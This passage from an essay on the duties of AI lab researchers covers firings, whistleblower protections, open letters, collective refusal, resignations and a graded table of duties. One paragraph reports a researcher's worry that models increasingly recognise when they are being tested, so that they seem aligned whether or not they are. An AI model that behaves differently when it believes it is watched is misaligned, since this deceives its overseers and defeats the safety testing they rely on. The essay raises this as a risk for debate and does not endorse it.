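OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers deny this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the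 company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' parting letter, which included staying open to outside researchers.

OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may fairly punish people who leak its designs. But if the remaining employees can't tell which conversations are forbidden, they are likely to avoid some that are allowed, whatever OpenAI intended.

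### Whistleblowing

Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to somebody who can act on it, usually against the employer's wishes. It is riskier than objecting internally because the whistleblower may lose her job and be sued. It is most useful when a lab is hiding something specific, such as a failed safety test. Hubinger didn't have to be a whistleblower to give his general warning, because Anthropic already says much the same.

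Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has given some lab staff legal protection when they report dangers. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a reasonable belief that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

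The new law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which fits Mona, who runs safety tests, much better than Piet, who does pretraining. Piet would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and training a dangerous model may be legal. The new law's list of recipients also leaves out journalists, the public and outside nonprofits, so a researcher who reports a real danger to someone at METR may have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general.

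Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that companies can check how often each employee opened a leaked document, and that someone agonising over whether to leak it tends to open it more often than most. It also warns that people give themselves away by complaining internally before they leak. A conscientious employee may therefore expose herself, because the ACM code expects her to give her leaders a chance to act first. The article recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers confidential legal advice. Her best option is probably to talk to a lawyer before complaining to anyone.

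### Speaking in public

Researchers can also speak publicly under their own names. After leaving OpenAI, William Saunders (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI was plausible in as little as three years and could help people create biological weapons. He also said that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. His claim about security was more valuable than his forecast, which was an opinion, because legislators could ask OpenAI whether it was true.

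Frontier researchers can explain things the public wouldn't otherwise know to ask about. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in the field welcomes the labs' calls for outside oversight but thinks that going more slowly won't be enough. The researcher argues that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so future tests will reveal almost nothing about how they would behave if nobody could stop them, and they will seem better and better aligned whether or not they are.

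If that is right, it undermines Amodei's hope of learning a great deal from another year or two with today's models. The statement's author fears that this may already be the last stage at which people can trust reassuring evidence. The claim may be too strong, since researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, which are harder for it to fake than its answers. But legislators need to hear about technical disputes like this one, and they are unlikely to unless people at the labs speak up.

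Speaking in public is less risky when many people do it together. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn people about AI risks. *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, criticises the signatories for writing about non-disclosure agreements instead of the dangers themselves. But those agreements helped determine who could describe the dangers. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. When Vox reported this in May 2024, the company apologised and released people from the promise. This is one of the better examples of speaking out bringing about change, and it reduced the financial risk for later employees who wanted to leave and speak.

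The largest letter so far is "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, whose signatories Derek Thompson accused of going straight back to work. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that they urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security could catch up. Most of them risked little by signing, since Amodei and other industry leaders also supported the letter, so the signatures are limited evidence of anyone's courage. The letter did bring the idea of a managed slowdown into public discussion, and Amodei used its phrase in his September essay. Thompson's complaint applies most strongly to signatories who have done nothing since.

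### Refusing together

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons. Other companies carried on with Maven, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons. So for several years the employees changed what Google did, but did not stop the technology.

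OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to quit can be in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the company had reinstated him and replaced most of the board. This is an awkward precedent for people worried about safety, because the board existed partly to restrain the company, and many of the staff who opposed it had valuable shares at stake. Still, it suggests that a lab can't easily ignore its researchers when most of them act at once.

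*Astral Codex Ten* argues that AI researchers should organise before they need to. American labour law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union, but not if they strike over a purely public danger. Even the risk of extinction probably doesn't count as a workplace issue, because it isn't specific to working conditions. According to the article, though, labs would hesitate to fire dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each. The law also excludes supervisors, which matters because the most influential researchers often manage teams.

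The most promising idea in the article is cooperation across companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want a design that is harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build it first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would also refuse to build it. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would need to fear that the other would build it. This is the assurance game described earlier, with employees providing the assurance that their employers can't. Meta or a Chinese lab could still go ahead, and *Astral Codex Ten* admits that one of its examples may be on the edge of what antitrust law allows.

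An organised group might also drift from its purpose. In a LessWrong discussion, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one commenter likes the idea of a union but worries that it would put salaries ahead of existential risk. Staff may also never vote to slow down if the value of their shares depends on winning the race.

### What resignations have achieved

A researcher who resigns gives up pay, unvested shares, access to the newest models and any say in what the lab does with them. One on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, then generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country.

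Jacob Coxon's resignation post eventually had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*. Nolan points out that others had left AI labs with similar warnings, but this time senior people who still worked there publicly agreed. This illustrates Hirschman's point that exit and voice can strengthen each other, because a critic could have dismissed Coxon as disgruntled but not Hubinger, who had stayed.

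The political results are harder to judge. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, four days after Coxon resigned. His resignation may have influenced them, but they might have endorsed a slower pace that month without it. The attack on Hugging Face in July had already frightened both the labs and the public, METR had published its findings about the attack in late August, and the attack was one of Coxon's own reasons for leaving.

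Congress has been slower. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that policy experts had thought in August that legislation was unlikely in the current session, though the resignation caught some legislators' attention. Another obstacle, according to Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), is that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. A former employee knows more than other critics, but some of the public will suspect her because she worked in the industry.

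Staff also seem to have grown more worried since. More than two dozen sources interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) said the gap between what AI can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders wanted their companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problem fixable. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back releases even when this was costly.

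Amodei announced Anthropic's slowdown six days later, but the leaks can't have caused the training delay, which the company had already disclosed in October. Internal pressure may have contributed before then, but nobody has published evidence of it.

### Why some people stay

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said in his frominside.ai interview that the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded" and that it was anybody's guess whether the result would be a cure for cancer or everyone's death. He is speaking out without quitting, and his job gives him an obvious reason to stay. If OpenAI is going to build these systems anyway, it needs people trying to make them do what their makers intend. Neel Nanda has a similar reason for staying at Google DeepMind.

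Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the day after Coxon resigned. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks the company could still reduce it significantly. He also sensibly asks the public to judge every AI developer, including the one he has just joined, by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

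A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* thinks such appointments have helped AI companies capture much of the safety movement over the past decade, because people who work with a company stop saying frankly what it is doing. Christiano is fairly frank about the danger in his statement, but he avoids criticising OpenAI in particular.

Estimates of expected deaths make staying at a lab look almost too easy to justify. On the earlier illustrative figures, a pretraining researcher adds 800 expected deaths over four years, or 200 a year. Suppose her objections could persuade the lab to adopt a safeguard that lowers extinction risk from 10% to 9.9%, which would prevent 8 million expected deaths. A 1 in 40,000 chance of succeeding each year would then offset the deaths she adds. Almost anyone at a frontier lab could believe they have that much influence,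 and nobody could disprove it.

But she might be as likely to win the same safeguard by resigning publicly, or by moving to a safety team and arguing for it there. Either would spare the public the 200 deaths. So she needs a reason to think that *this* job gives her more influence than the alternatives. Her record is the best evidence. If she has stayed for three years because of her influence and can't name a decision she changed, she is probably in Hirschman's trap.

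### A graded list of duties

Researchers owe the public different things depending on what they do, what they know and what they would lose by leaving. The duties below are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

| Duty | When it applies | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest about the risk, in public as in private | Always | People can't accept or refuse a risk they haven't heard about |
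| Find out what one's own work contributes | Always | Negligence and deliberate ignorance are poor excuses |
| Object inside, in writing | When a project seems too dangerous | Managers can't weigh what they don't know |
| Support rules that would bind every lab | When one's excuse is that rivals won't stop | The assurance game, and Cohen's demand for consistency |
| Refuse the task | When one can't justify its danger even to oneself | The arguments about recklessness and unaccepted risk |
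| Warn authorities or the public | When the lab hides a serious danger and objecting has failed or would be futile | The ACM code, and the public's claim to decide |
| Leave | When most of the job consists of such tasks, or the reason for staying no longer holds | Unaccepted risk, complicity and Rotblat's example |

No defence of frontier work excuses a researcher from the first two duties. If she thinks AI will probably save more lives than it takes, she should still tell people the odds as she sees them. The argument that someone else would do her job if she quit doesn't excuse her either, because another person's honesty can't make up for her silence when a legislator questions her. She can keep trade secrets and decline interviews, but if she tells her friends she is worried about extinction, she shouldn't tell Congress only about privacy.

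The duty to refuse is more debatable. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences will say it weakens as researchers become easier to replace, while Kutz would say it doesn't, as long as the joint project is wrong. They disagree less in practice, because replacements are rarely perfect and researchers usually give up little by refusing one task.

Leaving is the most demanding duty and has the most exceptions. Piet should stop doing pretraining, since he accepts a 10% risk and has no justification for adding to it, but he needn't leave the company if it will let him work on safety instead. Mona has no duty to leave as long as her tests can keep a dangerous model from being released. If managers began releasing models that failed her tests, her duty to warn the public would come before any duty to resign, because leaving quietly, as Rotblat did, would not change the danger.

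Dana's duty depends on facts about other labs that she can't fully check. If those labs offered to slow down on terms that outsiders could verify, and her own lab refused, she would be in the position Rotblat was in in 1944, and she should leave and explain why.
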